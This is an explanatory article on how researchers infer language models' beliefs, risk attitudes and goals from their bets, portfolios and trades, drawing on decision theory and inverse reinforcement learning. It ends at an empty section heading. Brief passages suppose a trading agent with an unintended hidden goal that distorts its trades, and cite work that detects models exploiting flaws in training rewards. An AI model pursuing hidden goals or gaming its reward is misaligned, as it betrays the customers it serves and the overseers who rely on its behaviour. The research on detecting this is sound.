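# Inferring an AI system's beliefs, risk attitudes and goals from its bets and trades

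## What bets and trades could reveal about an AI system

Economists have long tried to work out what people believe and want from how they bet, invest and trade. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now bet and trade too, and researchers have begun to try the same methods on them. These researchers are looking for a *decision model*, a combination of beliefs, attitude to risk, goals and procedure for choosing that would produce the observed choices. But quite different combinations can produce the same choices.

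Suppose a language model has 100 dollars and may stake any part of it, at even odds, on a central bank cutting interest rates next month. It stakes 40, so it will end with 140 dollars if the cut comes and 60 if it does not. Perhaps the model thinks a cut is very likely but is cautious with money. Perhaps it thinks a cut is only a little more likely than not and is fairly bold. The prompt may have told it to finish ahead of rival bettors, in which case the stake reflects the contest as much as the model's view of the central bank. Or the model may have no settled view about interest rates and be reproducing the kind of stake that human bettors describe in its training text. All four explanations fit this bet, but they differ on what the model would do if the odds, the instructions or the sums changed.

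### Expected utility and caution

Expected utility theory makes the difference between the cautious and bold explanations precise. An agent gives every outcome a numerical score, its utility, and chooses the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average score weighted by probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with an umbrella. Rain has a probability of 0.6. Carrying the umbrella scores 5 in any weather, while leaving it at home scores 0 in rain and 10 in sunshine. Leaving it has an expected utility of 4, so the agent should take it. If the scores are instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes keep their order, but leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 4.4 against 4 for taking it, so the agent should leave it. The right choice therefore depends on the gaps between utilities as well as their order. An observer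 can infer those gaps from choices between risky options, but not from a ranking of sure outcomes.

Each extra dollar usually adds less utility as wealth grows. Daniel Bernoulli argued in 1738 that a rich man, but not a pauper, could sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing, although the ticket is worth 10,000 on average for both. A common model sets utility equal to the logarithm of final wealth. Suppose an agent with this utility faces a 50-50 gamble between ending with 50 dollars and ending with 150. The average of the two logarithms is about 4.46, which is the logarithm of 86.6. The agent would therefore accept a sure 86.6 dollars in place of the gamble, even though the gamble averages 100. Economists call this amount the gamble's *certainty equivalent*, and an agent whose certainty equivalents fall below the average is *risk averse*.

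Back to the stake of 40 dollars. An agent that maximizes expected utility raises its stake until one more dollar would add as much expected utility through a win as it takes away through a loss. Under logarithmic utility an extra dollar is worth one divided by wealth, so 40 is the best stake when p/140 = (1 − p)/60, where p is the agent's probability for the rate cut. That gives p = 0.7. Other utility functions yield other beliefs from the same bet:

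| Utility of final wealth w | Certainty equivalent of a 50-50 gamble between 50 and 150 | Belief that makes 40 the best stake at even odds | Best stake for that agent at two to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| √w (bolder) | 93.3 | 60% | 74 |
| ln w | 86.6 | 70% | 55 |
| −1/w (more cautious) | 75.0 | 84% | 43 |

The boldest and the most cautious of these agents place the same bet, although their probabilities for the event differ by 24 percentage points. The bet does rule out an agent that cares only about its average payoff, because such an agent would stake everything if it thought the cut more likely than not, and nothing if it thought the cut less likely. A second bet at better odds would separate the three agents, but this relies on the strong assumption that they are the only candidates. The general problem is identification, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat,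 2026) describes as whether data can distinguish the true model from alternatives that look the same to an observer. A quantity is *identifiable* if ideal data of a given kind would narrow it to one value, and there are formal limits on how far any set of bets can do this for beliefs.

### Revealed preference

In 1938, Paul Samuelson proposed inferring consumers' preferences from their choices. A shopper who buys one basket of goods when they could have afforded another reveals a preference for the one they bought. This method, called *revealed preference*, requires a record of what the agent chose and what else it could have chosen.

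Even a full record of choices can mislead. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, retell the economist Amartya Sen's story about a dinner guest. Offered a large, a medium and a small apple, the guest takes the medium one. When the large apple is gone, the guest takes the small one. No ranking of the apples fits both choices, but the guest is being polite, not irrational. Dietrich and List conclude that choices routinely fit several explanations, and that researchers should then look for other kinds of evidence, such as the guest's own account.

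Some economists disagree, holding that a preference is only a summary of choices and that two theories that imply the same choices are the same theory. Dietrich and List answer that choices are evidence for preferences, as a vapor trail in a cloud chamber is evidence for a particle. Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, went further, arguing that economists should abandon the notion of revealed preference because it is unclear. The bet on interest rates shows one reason for unease, since an attitude to risk can be inferred from the 40 dollars only once the bettor's belief is known or assumed.

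One way to learn what a model believes is to ask it. A *stated belief* is the probability a model reports when asked, as opposed to the probability that its bets imply. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, use stated beliefs to interpret medical decisions. If a model diagnoses an illness that it thinks is 50% likely, the diagnosis makes sense as long as missing the illness is at least as bad as a false alarm. If it thinks the illness is 20% likely, missing it must be at least four times as bad. So the researchers ask for the probability separately from the diagnosis and treat it as a stand-in for the belief behind the decision. This is sensible, but it assumes that the model's decision reflects the probability it reports, which could be false.

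Another way to deal with part of the problem is to run an *experimental asset market*, in which the researcher sets the probabilities. Porter and Smith's *Stock Market Bubbles in the Laboratory* describes a design in which each trader starts with cash and shares, and the shares pay an average dividend of 24 cents in each of 15 trading periods. A share's *fundamental value*, the expected total of its remaining dividends, is therefore 3.60 dollars at the start and 24 cents just before the last payment. The experimenters announce this value before every period and pay traders their earnings in real money at the end. Researchers can easily show that a price is too high in this market, which is hard to do outside the laboratory because hardly anyone knows an asset's fundamental value. *Bubbles, Crashes, and Endogenous Expectations in Experimental Spot Asset Markets*, the classic study by Williams,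 Suchanek and Smith (1988), reports a price bubble followed by a crash in 14 of 22 experiments.

A trader who pays $5 for a share worth $3.60 has no better information about the dividends than anyone else. The trader may be confused, enjoy risk, or expect to resell at a higher price. The trade doesn't reveal what the trader believes about the other traders, which is a reason to ask participants for price forecasts alongside their trades. In some designs, participants only forecast.

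### How a language model arrives at a choice

A language model produces text one *token* (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time. For each one, it computes a raw score, or *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula converts the scores into probabilities, and a random draw picks the token. Suppose the model must answer A to accept a bet or B to decline it, with logits of 2 for A and 1 for B and negligible scores for everything else. The probability of each answer is proportional to exp(logit/temperature), where *temperature* is a setting that controls the randomness of the draw. The model accepts the bet 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5 and 62% at 2. The person running the model usually picks the temperature, so some of the apparent indecision in the model's choices comes from that setting.

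In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) treat a model's logits as a measure of how strongly it favors each option. They do this for forced single-token answers, which they compare to quick, associative human judgment. A model that writes several pages of reasoning before it bets may well choose differently.

A model's *prompt* is everything it reads before it answers: the question, any instructions, and perhaps a persona to adopt. Its *context window* is the stretch of text it can take into account, and by default nothing carries over from one conversation to the next. Researchers can therefore ask a model the same question a hundred times in fresh context windows without it remembering the earlier times, which is impossible with people. Yamin and colleagues use separate context windows to keep the model's stated probability apart from its decision.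 If an experiment needs the model to remember earlier rounds, researchers have to build in that memory. In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) ran an asset market with language models as the traders and had each model write notes for itself to read in the next round.

The prompt also creates problems somewhat different from those economists face with human subjects. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) found that giving a model a persona, such as an occupation, significantly changed its preferences in economic games. They also reviewed twelve published experiments and found that six offered the model no incentive, while the others described a hypothetical payment in some or all of their tasks. Economists pay human subjects so that their choices have consequences, but telling a model it will earn money only adds text to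 its prompt. Instructions also affect what trades can reveal. Henning and colleagues told their traders to maximize profit, so the trades are evidence of how the models pursue that goal, and much weaker evidence of what they would pursue without it.

Developers can change a model more deeply by *fine-tuning* it, which means training it further toward some objective. This changes its weights, the numbers that determine its computations. Developers of *open-weight* models publish the weights, so anyone with enough computing power can run the model and record its logits and intermediate values. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the internals of their proprietary models hidden, so outsiders have to estimate the models' preferences from repeated answers, much as they would with people.

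### Prediction, as-if fit and mechanism

Someone who fits a decision model to a language model's choices might only want to predict its next choice. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to seven language models' choices between pairs of outcomes, in domains such as animals, countries and policy. These utilities predicted choices left out of the fitting with an average accuracy of 94.4%. But the study's behavioral experiments found a gap between the utilities and what the models did, so predictions that hold for one type of choice may fail for another.

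A different aim is to find a belief and a utility function such that the agent chooses *as if* it were maximizing expected utility. An expert billiard player shoots as if solving equations of motion, though nobody supposes that the player solves them. This kind of fit can be tested exactly. For example, *Revealed Rationality* (2026) discusses the result that an agent's probabilities are coherent exactly when no one can sell it a set of bets that is sure to lose money. But passing such a test shows only that some pair of belief and utility function fits the choices, and as the table of stakes shows, several pairs may fit.

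The most demanding aim is to describe the mechanism, meaning the computation that produces the choice. Dietrich and List borrow a distinction from the decision theorist Peter Wakker between models whose predictions match the facts and models whose inner workings match them too. For the bet on interest rates, a claim about mechanism might be that something inside the language model represents a 70% chance of a cut, and that changing it would change the stake. If the language model only imitates human bettors, it may contain no such representation, even if a belief of 70% fits its bets well.

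How much anyone needs to infer about an AI system depends on the use. In September 2026 the brokerage Robinhood gave its roughly 29 million customers access to trading agents that run on OpenAI and Anthropic models (Roberts, 2026, *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*). A customer can order a purchase of Ford shares or have the agent look for opportunities overnight, which leaves far more to the agent. Buchanan and Foster point out that people cannot spell out their preferences for every decision an agent will meet, so the model's default attitude to risk guides the decisions they haven't covered. When many agents trade in one market, that default can affect how the market allocates resources. Good predictions of the agents' behavior would meet much of the need here, if they also held in untested market conditions.

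Checking a model's reports about itself requires at least an as-if description. Yamin and colleagues ask models how they weigh a missed illness against a false alarm, then compare the answers with the weights that best explain the models' diagnoses. Unwanted goals are harder to detect. For example, an agent told to maximize a customer's returns might keep overpaying for one company's shares. It may have picked up an unintended goal or may just overrate the company, and its trades may not show which. The difference matters because better information could correct the mistaken belief but would leave the goal in place.

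The evidence on these questions comes from formal theory, from choice experiments with lotteries, portfolios and bets, from laboratory markets, and from records of models trading with real money. In lottery experiments, researchers can set every probability, but the winnings are usually imaginary. Real trading has real stakes, but nobody knows the true probabilities. Researchers also use *internal readouts*, which are estimates of a belief or preference made from a model's activations with tools such as probes, sparse autoencoders and steering. Most models' true beliefs and preferences are unknown, so researchers can't check any of these estimates directly. They can, however, train a model to have a particular preference and test whether a method recovers it.

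## Separating beliefs from risk attitudes in theory

In the 1930s Bruno de Finetti defined a person's probability for an event as the price at which they would either buy or sell a ticket that pays one dollar if the event happens and nothing if it does not. Someone whose price is 70 cents has, by this definition, a probability of 70% for the event. Frank Ramsey, in an essay published in 1931, recognized that an extra dollar does not always add the same utility, and proposed measuring an agent's utilities first and its beliefs afterwards. In 1954 Leonard Savage showed that if an agent's choices among bets are consistent in certain ways, then one set of probabilities and essentially one utility function explain them all, as long as a prize is worth the same whichever event it depends on.

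De Finetti's definition is the easiest to apply because it needs only a price. But *De Finetti was Right* (Nau, 2001) points out that the price can depend on how much the agent values money in each outcome, as well as on how likely it thinks the outcome is.

### Betting odds mix belief with the value of money

Suppose an agent thinks that outcomes A and B are equally likely. It has logarithmic utility and, because of an earlier investment, will have 100 dollars if A happens and 50 if B happens. Its *marginal utility*, the utility that one more dollar would add, is 1/100 in A and 1/50 in B, so a dollar is worth twice as much to it in B. Suppose it can buy a small ticket that pays out if A happens, at a price of q per dollar of payout. For each dollar of payout, the agent gains 1 − q if A happens and loses q if B happens, so it is indifferent when 0.5 × (1 − q)/100 = 0.5 × q/50. This gives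 q = 1/3, so the agent bets as if A had a probability of one third, although it believes the probability is one half.

Economists call this one third the agent's *risk-neutral probability* for A, because an agent that did not mind risk would have to believe it in order to accept the same odds. The general formula is

risk-neutral probability of s = p(s) × u′(w(s)) / [sum of p(t) × u′(w(t)) over all outcomes t],

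where p is the agent's belief, w(s) its wealth in outcome s and u′ its marginal utility. Pennock and Wellman (2013), in *Compact Securities Markets for Pareto Optimal Reallocation of Risk*, note that an observer can work out these probabilities uniquely, but not the beliefs behind them. Asking an agent at what prices it would buy or sell lottery tickets reveals the left-hand side of the formula.

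The two numbers agree if the agent cares only about its average payoff, or if it has the same wealth in every outcome. *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, 1999) sets out what this means for several ways of eliciting a probability. Suppose the agent has no stake in the event, and the researcher asks what it would pay for a note that pays out if the event happens. The answer can still differ from the agent's belief, because buying the note gives the agent a stake. The difference approaches zero as the payments do.

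Trading can make the gap much wider. If two agents have different risk-neutral probabilities for an event, both would gain by trading at a price between the two, so they keep trading until their probabilities match each other and the market price. By then, an optimist will hold many tickets on the event, and a pessimist will hold few or have sold some. Both would now give the market price as the fair price for one more small ticket, so their disagreement shows only in their holdings.

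### How a second price helps

The size of a holding is therefore informative, particularly when a researcher can change the price. Suppose an agent must spend 75 dollars on claims 1 and 2. Each claim pays a dollar if its outcome occurs, and exactly one of the two outcomes will occur. The agent has *constant relative risk aversion*, which means that its marginal utility at wealth w is w to the power −g. Setting g = 1 gives logarithmic utility, and a higher g means more caution. At the best portfolio, the last cent spent on each claim adds the same expected utility. If x₁ and x₂ are the claims bought and q₁ and q₂ their prices, this means

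ln(x₁/x₂) = (1/g) × [ln(p/(1 − p)) − ln(q₁/q₂)].

When each claim costs 50 cents, the agent buys 100 of claim 1 and 50 of claim 2. An agent with p = 2/3 and g = 1 would do this, and so would a more confident and more cautious agent with p = 0.8 and g = 2. Every value of g fits this purchase if paired with the right belief. The researcher then raises the price of claim 1 to 67 cents and lowers the price of claim 2 to 33 cents, and the agent buys 75 of each. The left side of the equation is then zero, so p/(1 − p) must equal the price ratio of 2, whatever g is. So p = 2/3, and the first purchase then implies that g = 1.

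| Prices of claims 1 and 2 | Purchases if p = 2/3, g = 1 | Purchases if p = 0.8, g = 2 | Purchases if p = 1/2, g = 1 and utility in outcome 1 counts double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50¢ and 50¢ | 100 and 50 | 100 and 50 | 100 and 50 |
| 67¢ and 33¢ | 75 and 75 | 83 and 59 | 75 and 75 |
| 33¢ and 67¢ | 150 and 37.5 | 132 and 47 | 150 and 37.5 |

The second purchase reveals the agent's belief because it leaves equal wealth in both outcomes, so the agent's marginal utilities are equal and cancel. This works for any smooth, risk-averse utility function that is the same in both outcomes, not just those with constant relative risk aversion. For the model that staked 40 of its 100 dollars on an interest-rate cut, a researcher could vary the odds until the model bet nothing on either side. If a ticket on the cut then cost 70 cents, the model's belief would be 70%, however cautious it was.

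We can use the third row of the table to check the assumed formula. Under that formula, an agent with p = 2/3 and g = 1 buys 150 and 37.5. If it buys other amounts, either it chose with some error or the formula is wrong. There are also tests of whether any belief and utility function could fit a set of choices.

### What asset demand can identify

Real assets are harder to work with than these claims because a share pays something in many outcomes, and there are usually far fewer assets than outcomes. Philip Dybvig and Herakles Polemarchakis showed in 1981 that demand for such assets can still identify an investor's utility function if the researcher already knows the probabilities of the payoffs and the investor maximizes expected utility with the same utility function in every outcome. *Recoverability of risk and time preferences* (Polemarchakis and Selden, 1984) explains that Dybvig and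 Polemarchakis used weaker assumptions about the utility function than earlier work had, by adding an asset with a certain payoff.

Beliefs and utility are harder to recover together. In *The identification of beliefs from asset demand* (Kübler and Polemarchakis, 2015), the researcher knows neither, nor the investor's future income, but sees how much the investor spends today and how much of each asset the investor buys, for every combination of prices and initial wealth in some range, while the investor's beliefs stay fixed. The proof first recovers the utility function from today's spending, which is possible if the function is smooth enough that its behavior near one point determines it everywhere. It then recovers the beliefs from asset demand, which is possible if each possible outcome affects how demand responds to prices differently. Formally, the utilities of the portfolio in the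 different outcomes, as functions of the holdings, must be linearly independent of one another and of a constant.

The failures show what this condition is for:

- An investor with logarithmic utility, one risky asset and no future income puts a fixed share of wealth into the asset, whatever the asset might pay. The logarithm of payoff times holdings is the logarithm of the payoff plus that of the holdings, so the payoff drops out of the decision. Optimists and pessimists buy the same amount.
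- An investor with quadratic utility looks only at the averages, variances and covariances of the payoffs. Beliefs about rare crashes that leave these unchanged leave no trace in demand.
- Under constant absolute risk aversion, where caution does not vary with wealth, a safe asset cannot reveal beliefs about future income. If u(x) = −exp(−x), an investor who expects an income of 0 or 1 with equal probability buys exactly what an investor certain of 0.38 would buy.

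Kübler and Polemarchakis give several conditions that rule out such cases. One sufficient condition is that a safe asset is available and marginal utility grows without limit as wealth falls to zero. Logarithmic utility has this property, so an observer can tell the optimist and pessimist in the first case apart once they can also buy a safe asset.

All this assumes a complete demand function, which nobody has. In their *Supplement to "The Identification of Beliefs from Asset Demand"* (2017), Kübler and Polemarchakis note that a finite number of observations cannot identify beliefs, but prove that the estimates converge on the true beliefs as the observed prices fill in a region ever more densely. The two-price example needed only two observations because it assumed a formula for utility. In *Recovering Utility* (2023), Chambers, Echenique and Lambert show that convergence can fail, because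 a sequence of utility functions can fit ever larger sets of choices without approaching the function that produced them. They rule this out by studying bets with money prizes and assuming that the agent prefers a bet that pays more in every outcome. Their method also works when the agent makes mistakes, as long as it is always more likely to choose the option it prefers.

A single portfolio reveals less. According to *Rationalizing Investors Choice* (Bernard, Chen and Vanduffel, 2018), many utility functions fit one portfolio when the number of outcomes is finite, even if their probabilities are known. With a continuous range of outcomes, only one risk-averse utility function fits. But this result also covers investors who do not maximize expected utility, such as those who follow cumulative prospect theory, in which people distort probabilities and treat losses differently from gains. Any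 portfolio they choose would also have been chosen by some risk-averse expected-utility maximizer. So even when only one utility function fits, the agent may not be maximizing it.

Watching an agent over a long time doesn't necessarily help either. *Utility theory front to back* (Cox, Hobson and Obłój, 2012) shows that if an agent with no risky investments runs down its savings over time, infinitely many utility functions fit its spending. As the agent consumes more, its risk aversion falls under some of these functions and rises under others. Its choices reveal more about its utility function when it also decides how much to put into a risky asset.

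### When money is worth more in one outcome

Changing the prices cannot distinguish the agent in the table's last column from the first agent. This agent thinks the outcomes are equally likely but gets twice as much utility from any amount of money in outcome 1. Its choices depend on belief multiplied by utility, so outcome 1 gets a weight of 1/2 × 2 and outcome 2 a weight of 1/2 × 1. The first agent's weights are 2/3 and 1/3. Both ratios are two to one, so the two agents buy the same claims at every price, even though the first gives outcome 1 a probability of 67% and the other gives it 50%.

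This is *state-dependent utility*. *Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2023) shows that an observer can replace an agent's true belief with any other that gives every outcome some probability, rescale the utility in each outcome to compensate, and explain every choice just as well.

In Tsakas's example, a woman's husband is paralyzed by a serious illness and may not recover. She would pay at most 10,000 dollars for insurance that pays 100,000 if he does not recover. If money is worth the same to her either way, she thinks he has a 90% chance of recovering. But she may value money more if he recovers and they can spend it together. If it is worth twice as much to her then, the same decision implies that she puts his chance of recovery at 82%, and if it is worth three times as much, 75%. In letters to the economist Robert Aumann about a similar case, Savage admitted that the problem was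 serious but wrote, "I am willing to live with it until something better comes along".

Nau thinks that no probability measures pure belief, free of attitudes to money, and that we should study betting rates instead. *Arbitrage Rationality Equilibrium* (Nau and McCardle, 1991), an analysis of markets and games, also treats personal probabilities and utilities as inseparable. This position is reasonable for someone who only wants to predict bets, since the agents in the first and last columns will always bet alike, but it is less satisfying for someone who wants to use what an agent knows. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (Tsakas, 2022) gives the example of an investor who consults a real-estate expert about house prices. The investor needs to know what the expert believes about prices and does not care whether the expert will buy a house.

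The distinction also matters for the trading agent that keeps overpaying for one company's shares. If the agent has acquired a goal that it can pursue only if the company survives, money may be worth more to it when the company survives than when the company fails. Its bets would then make it look optimistic about the company, even if it isn't.

### Remedies and what they assume

Tsakas's remedy is to ask about a different event. Suppose the sick man is in a drug trial and has a 50% chance of receiving the drug instead of a placebo. The researcher offers the man's wife bets on which one he got. Some bets are valid only if he recovers, and others only if he does not. If he has recovered, she presumably does not care which pill he took, so money is worth the same to her in either case and its value cancels out.

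Suppose her bets reveal a 20% probability that he had the placebo if he recovers, and 60% if he does not. Weighted by her probabilities of recovery and non-recovery, these must average to the 50% she was told, so her overall probability of recovery must be 25%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, then gives her probability that he recovers on the placebo as 0.2 × 0.25/0.5 = 10%. This is also her probability that he would recover without the trial, which is what the researcher wanted to know.

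The method assumes that she doesn't care about the pill once she knows whether he has recovered. It no longer has to assume that she values money equally whether or not he recovers. The new assumption is easier to accept, though it would fail if the drug had bad side effects. She must also believe the 50% figure, think that the drug makes a difference, and update coherently. Where there is no drug trial, Tsakas suggests using a diagnosis from a doctor who is equally likely to be an expert or a charlatan. A researcher could easily write this kind of evidence into a language model's prompt.

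In 2019 the economist Jay Lu proposed another remedy, which uses the way an agent's bets change when it gets new information. Suppose an agent thinks an event 50% likely but values money twice as much if it happens, so it bets at odds of two to one, as if the event were 67% likely. It then receives a report that is equally likely to be good or bad news. Good news raises its belief to 80% and bad news lowers it to 20%, so its bets now imply 89% after good news and 33% after bad news. Those average 61%, but a coherent agent's expected belief after a report has to equal its belief before, which the bets put at 67%. The numbers agree only if the researcher assumes that money is worth exactly twice as much to the agent when the event happens. The method requires that the agent update by Bayes' rule and expect good news as often as it really comes. It also requires many choices under different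 amounts of information, which are hard to collect from people but much easier to collect from a language model.

Some researchers also propose raising the stakes until any limited interest the agent has in the event itself becomes negligible, which requires either enormous payments or imaginary ones. Others would let the agent influence the event and observe where it makes an effort. Tsakas notes that economists have not settled on any of these methods as standard.

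### Scoring rules and corrections for risk

Researchers often ask an agent for a probability directly and pay for accuracy. A *proper scoring rule* is a payment scheme under which an honest report earns the most on average. Under a quadratic rule, for example, reporting a probability r earns 100 × (1 − (1 − r)²) dollars if the event happens and 100 × (1 − r²) if it does not. An agent that believes the event is 80% likely would earn 96 or 36 dollars by reporting 80%, for an average of 84. Reporting 70% would earn it 91 or 51 dollars, for an average of 83.

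A cautious agent may prefer the second report, which pays one dollar less on average but 15 dollars more in the bad case. If the agent has logarithmic utility and no other money, its best report is slightly below 70%. With another 100 dollars, its best report is about 75%, and the distortion disappears as the payments become small compared with its wealth. Risk aversion therefore pushes reports toward 50%. Sonnemans and Offerman (2001), in *Is the Quadratic Scoring Rule really incentive compatible?*, add that people may also distort probabilities when choosing between options, and propose a method to correct the reports for both effects.

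Calibration, developed by Offerman and co-authors in a 2009 paper, uses events with known probabilities, such as dice rolls. If an agent reports 70% for an event it knows to be 80% likely, a report of 70% about an election probably also reflects a belief of 80%. The method doesn't require a formula for the agent's utility, but charting each agent's distortion takes many questions. It also assumes that the agent distorts its reports about elections in the same way as its reports about dice.

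Alternatively, researchers can reward the agent with chances of winning a prize. In the scheme that Sandroni and Shmaya describe, the scoring rule determines the agent's chance of getting the larger of two rewards. A report of 80% would bring a 96% chance of the larger reward if the event happens and 36% if it does not. Expected utility rises in proportion to the chance of winning, so an agent that maximizes it reports honestly however cautious it is with money. Kadane and colleagues find that a simpler procedure has the same advantage. The researcher lets the agent choose between a prize if the event happens and the same prize with a known chance, and varies that chance until the agent is indifferent. Both options involve the same two amounts of money, so their utilities cancel.

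Neither approach handles state-dependent utility. Under the lottery-ticket scheme, an agent that thinks an event has a 50% chance of happening, but values the larger reward twice as much if it happens, will report 67%. The scheme also fails if the agent distorts probabilities, though calibration can correct for that distortion.

### Unseen fallbacks

So far we have assumed that the researcher knows what the agent stands to win and lose. But the agent may also have a fallback, such as bankruptcy, a bailout or a different job. *Outside options and risk attitude* (Curello, Sinander and Whitmeyer, 2025) studies an agent that can see the result of its gamble and then take the fallback instead if that is better.

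An agent with logarithmic utility would normally give up a 50-50 gamble between $50 and $150 for a sure $86.60. If it can always fall back on $80, the gamble is effectively between $80 and $150, and the agent values it at about $110. An observer who does not know about the fallback sees the agent turn down a sure $105 for a gamble that averages $100, and wrongly concludes that it enjoys risk.

Curello and colleagues prove that access to a fallback always makes an agent's choices less risk averse, as long as the fallback's value is independent of the gamble. They also prove the converse, that a fallback could explain any reduction in risk aversion. If a researcher cannot rule out a fallback, the agent's choices give only a lower bound on how risk averse it really is. Other risks to an agent's wealth can make its choices either more or less risk averse.

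A trading agent that manages a customer's account loses nothing of its own when a trade goes wrong. In a simulation that ends when the money runs out, a loss of 500 dollars may be no worse for the agent than a loss of 100. Bold trading in either case is weak evidence of a taste for risk.

### Harder assumptions for language models

Some of these assumptions are easier to satisfy with a language model than with a person. A person's salary, debts or relatives can give them a stake in the outcome. A researcher who starts a model in a fresh context window can list everything it has been told about its wealth. The researcher can also offer it hundreds of prices, each in a separate window, which helps meet the requirement for dense data. What the model learned in training is harder to control.

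Beliefs have to stay fixed while prices change, and this is more doubtful for a model than for a person. Every price is part of the prompt, and a model that reads that a ticket costs 67 cents may take the price as evidence that the event is likely, as people also do. But a model's choices can also shift with a persona or some other detail of the prompt, so two questions about different prices may in effect go to two slightly different agents. Asking about events whose probabilities the model has good reason to be sure of would reduce the problem, but would also reveal less about its beliefs.

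An agent may also doubt the odds it is given. With known odds, expected utility theory implies that someone who keeps refusing small, favorable gambles must also refuse absurdly good large ones. *Calibrating the Subjective* (2024) avoids that conclusion for people by letting them hold their own probabilities, even in a laboratory where the experimenter has announced the odds. Human subjects can at least inspect the coin or watch the draw, but a language model has only a sentence saying that the coin is fair, and it may have read many puzzles in which such a sentence was meant to mislead. If it doubts the odds, the researcher will mistake its doubt for risk aversion. This problem affects both the calibration method and the drug-trial method, since each starts from a probability that the researcher supplies.

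Chambers and colleagues allow for random error but require the agent to choose its preferred option more often than the alternative. Sampling at a higher temperature doesn't violate this requirement, because it brings the probabilities of the two answers closer together without reversing their order. A bias toward the option labeled A can reverse the order when the agent values two bets almost equally. To correct for this, researchers can swap the labels and average the results.

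The result on asset demand also relies on what an investor spends today, and a language model spends nothing on itself. An experimenter could invent something for the model to buy, but its purchases would reveal its utility for money only if it cared about what it bought. Nearly all the methods in this section assume that the agent wants the money, which is a safe assumption about a person who can keep the winnings. A language model may want to follow its instructions, to give the answer a careful assistant would give, or nothing that a utility function over dollars can describe. Inference is even harder when the agent's goals are unknown and it may also pursue them badly.

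## Inferring goals when the agent may be irrational

A trader may sell a share today to buy it back more cheaply tomorrow, so a single trade can be a poor guide to what the trader wants. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, machine-learning researchers try to infer goals from whole sequences of actions. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a *reward function* that scores each situation or action, and an algorithm learns a *policy* (a rule for what to do in every situation) that earns a high total score. In inverse reinforcement learning, researchers start with the policy and look for a reward function that would explain it.

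Economists independently developed much the same method, as *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) explains. Researchers in both fields infer rewards, rather than just copying behavior, so that they can predict what agents will do in new conditions. For example, one group of economists inferred Danish car buyers' preferences under a very high tax on new cars, then predicted the effects of lower taxes that Denmark had hardly tried. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer how travelers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery.

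### What more environments can reveal

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) describes three reasons why many reward functions can fit one policy. The first is that a constant reward fits all behavior, because an agent that gets the same reward whatever it does has no reason to prefer any policy. The second is that rescaling a reward function, or adding a constant to it, doesn't change what the agent should do. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four situations lead to the same choices as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Amin and Singh call these two problems *representational*, and no experiment can remove them. But the choice of scale is harmless, like the choice between dollars and cents.

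The third problem is that the researcher may have watched the agent in too few environments. Suppose an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to square X. Perhaps only X is rewarding, or perhaps square Y, which lies on the way, gives a smaller reward. The researcher can find out which by moving the walls so that X is far away and Y is close. Amin and Singh call this kind of ambiguity *experimental*.

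A researcher who can design any environment provably needs only a few to learn how much an agent values each situation relative to the best and worst ones. The researcher first has the agent choose between pairs of situations to find the best and worst. For every other situation, the agent then chooses between staying there and a gamble between the best and the worst, and the researcher adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent. One environment can test many situations at once, so doubling the number of situations adds only a couple of environments. Researchers usually have less control. In simulated mazes of 100 squares, the best estimate from a single maze still got at least one square's reward wrong by more than 5 on a scale of 0 to 10.

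Amin and Singh assume the agent always acts optimally. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study an agent that chooses at random but favors better actions. The probability of each action is proportional to exp(value/λ), the formula language models use to pick tokens, with λ as the temperature. An action's value is its immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the situation it leads to, where γ is a discount factor that reflects how the agent cares less about later rewards.

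Suppose an agent can pay 2 points for a ticket that returns 5 points one period later, and γ is 0.8. Buying is worth −2 + 0.8 × 5 = 2 points more than not buying. A second agent enjoys the act of buying, which is worth 2 points to it after the price, and doesn't care about the payout. If λ is 1, both agents buy 88% of the time. Cao and colleagues prove that this problem is general. For any values v that we care to assign to the situations, the reward function

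reward(s, a) = λ × ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (expected v of the next situation)

produces exactly the observed policy, where π(a|s) is the probability of action a in situation s. With ten situations and three actions in each, there are 30 unknown rewards but only 20 independent probabilities to observe, which leaves ten numbers free. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) restates the result and stresses that richer data from the same environment doesn't help.

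Observing the two agents in a second environment usually distinguishes them. If the researcher halves the chance that the ticket pays out, the first agent buys half the time, while the second still buys 88% of the time. Cao and colleagues prove that an agent's behavior in two sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors, is enough to identify its reward function up to an added constant, if the researcher knows λ, the discount factors and how each environment works.

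Language models that trade raise further complications. *IR³* (2026) uses inverse reinforcement learning to look for models that exploit flaws in their training rewards. It can identify a reward only up to a constant that differs from prompt to prompt, so its estimates can be used to compare two answers to the same prompt, but not answers to different prompts. In a market, each trader's best action also depends on what the others do. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) finds that one player's best response to a single fixed strategy may not be enough to identify that player's reward.

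### Agents that change their minds

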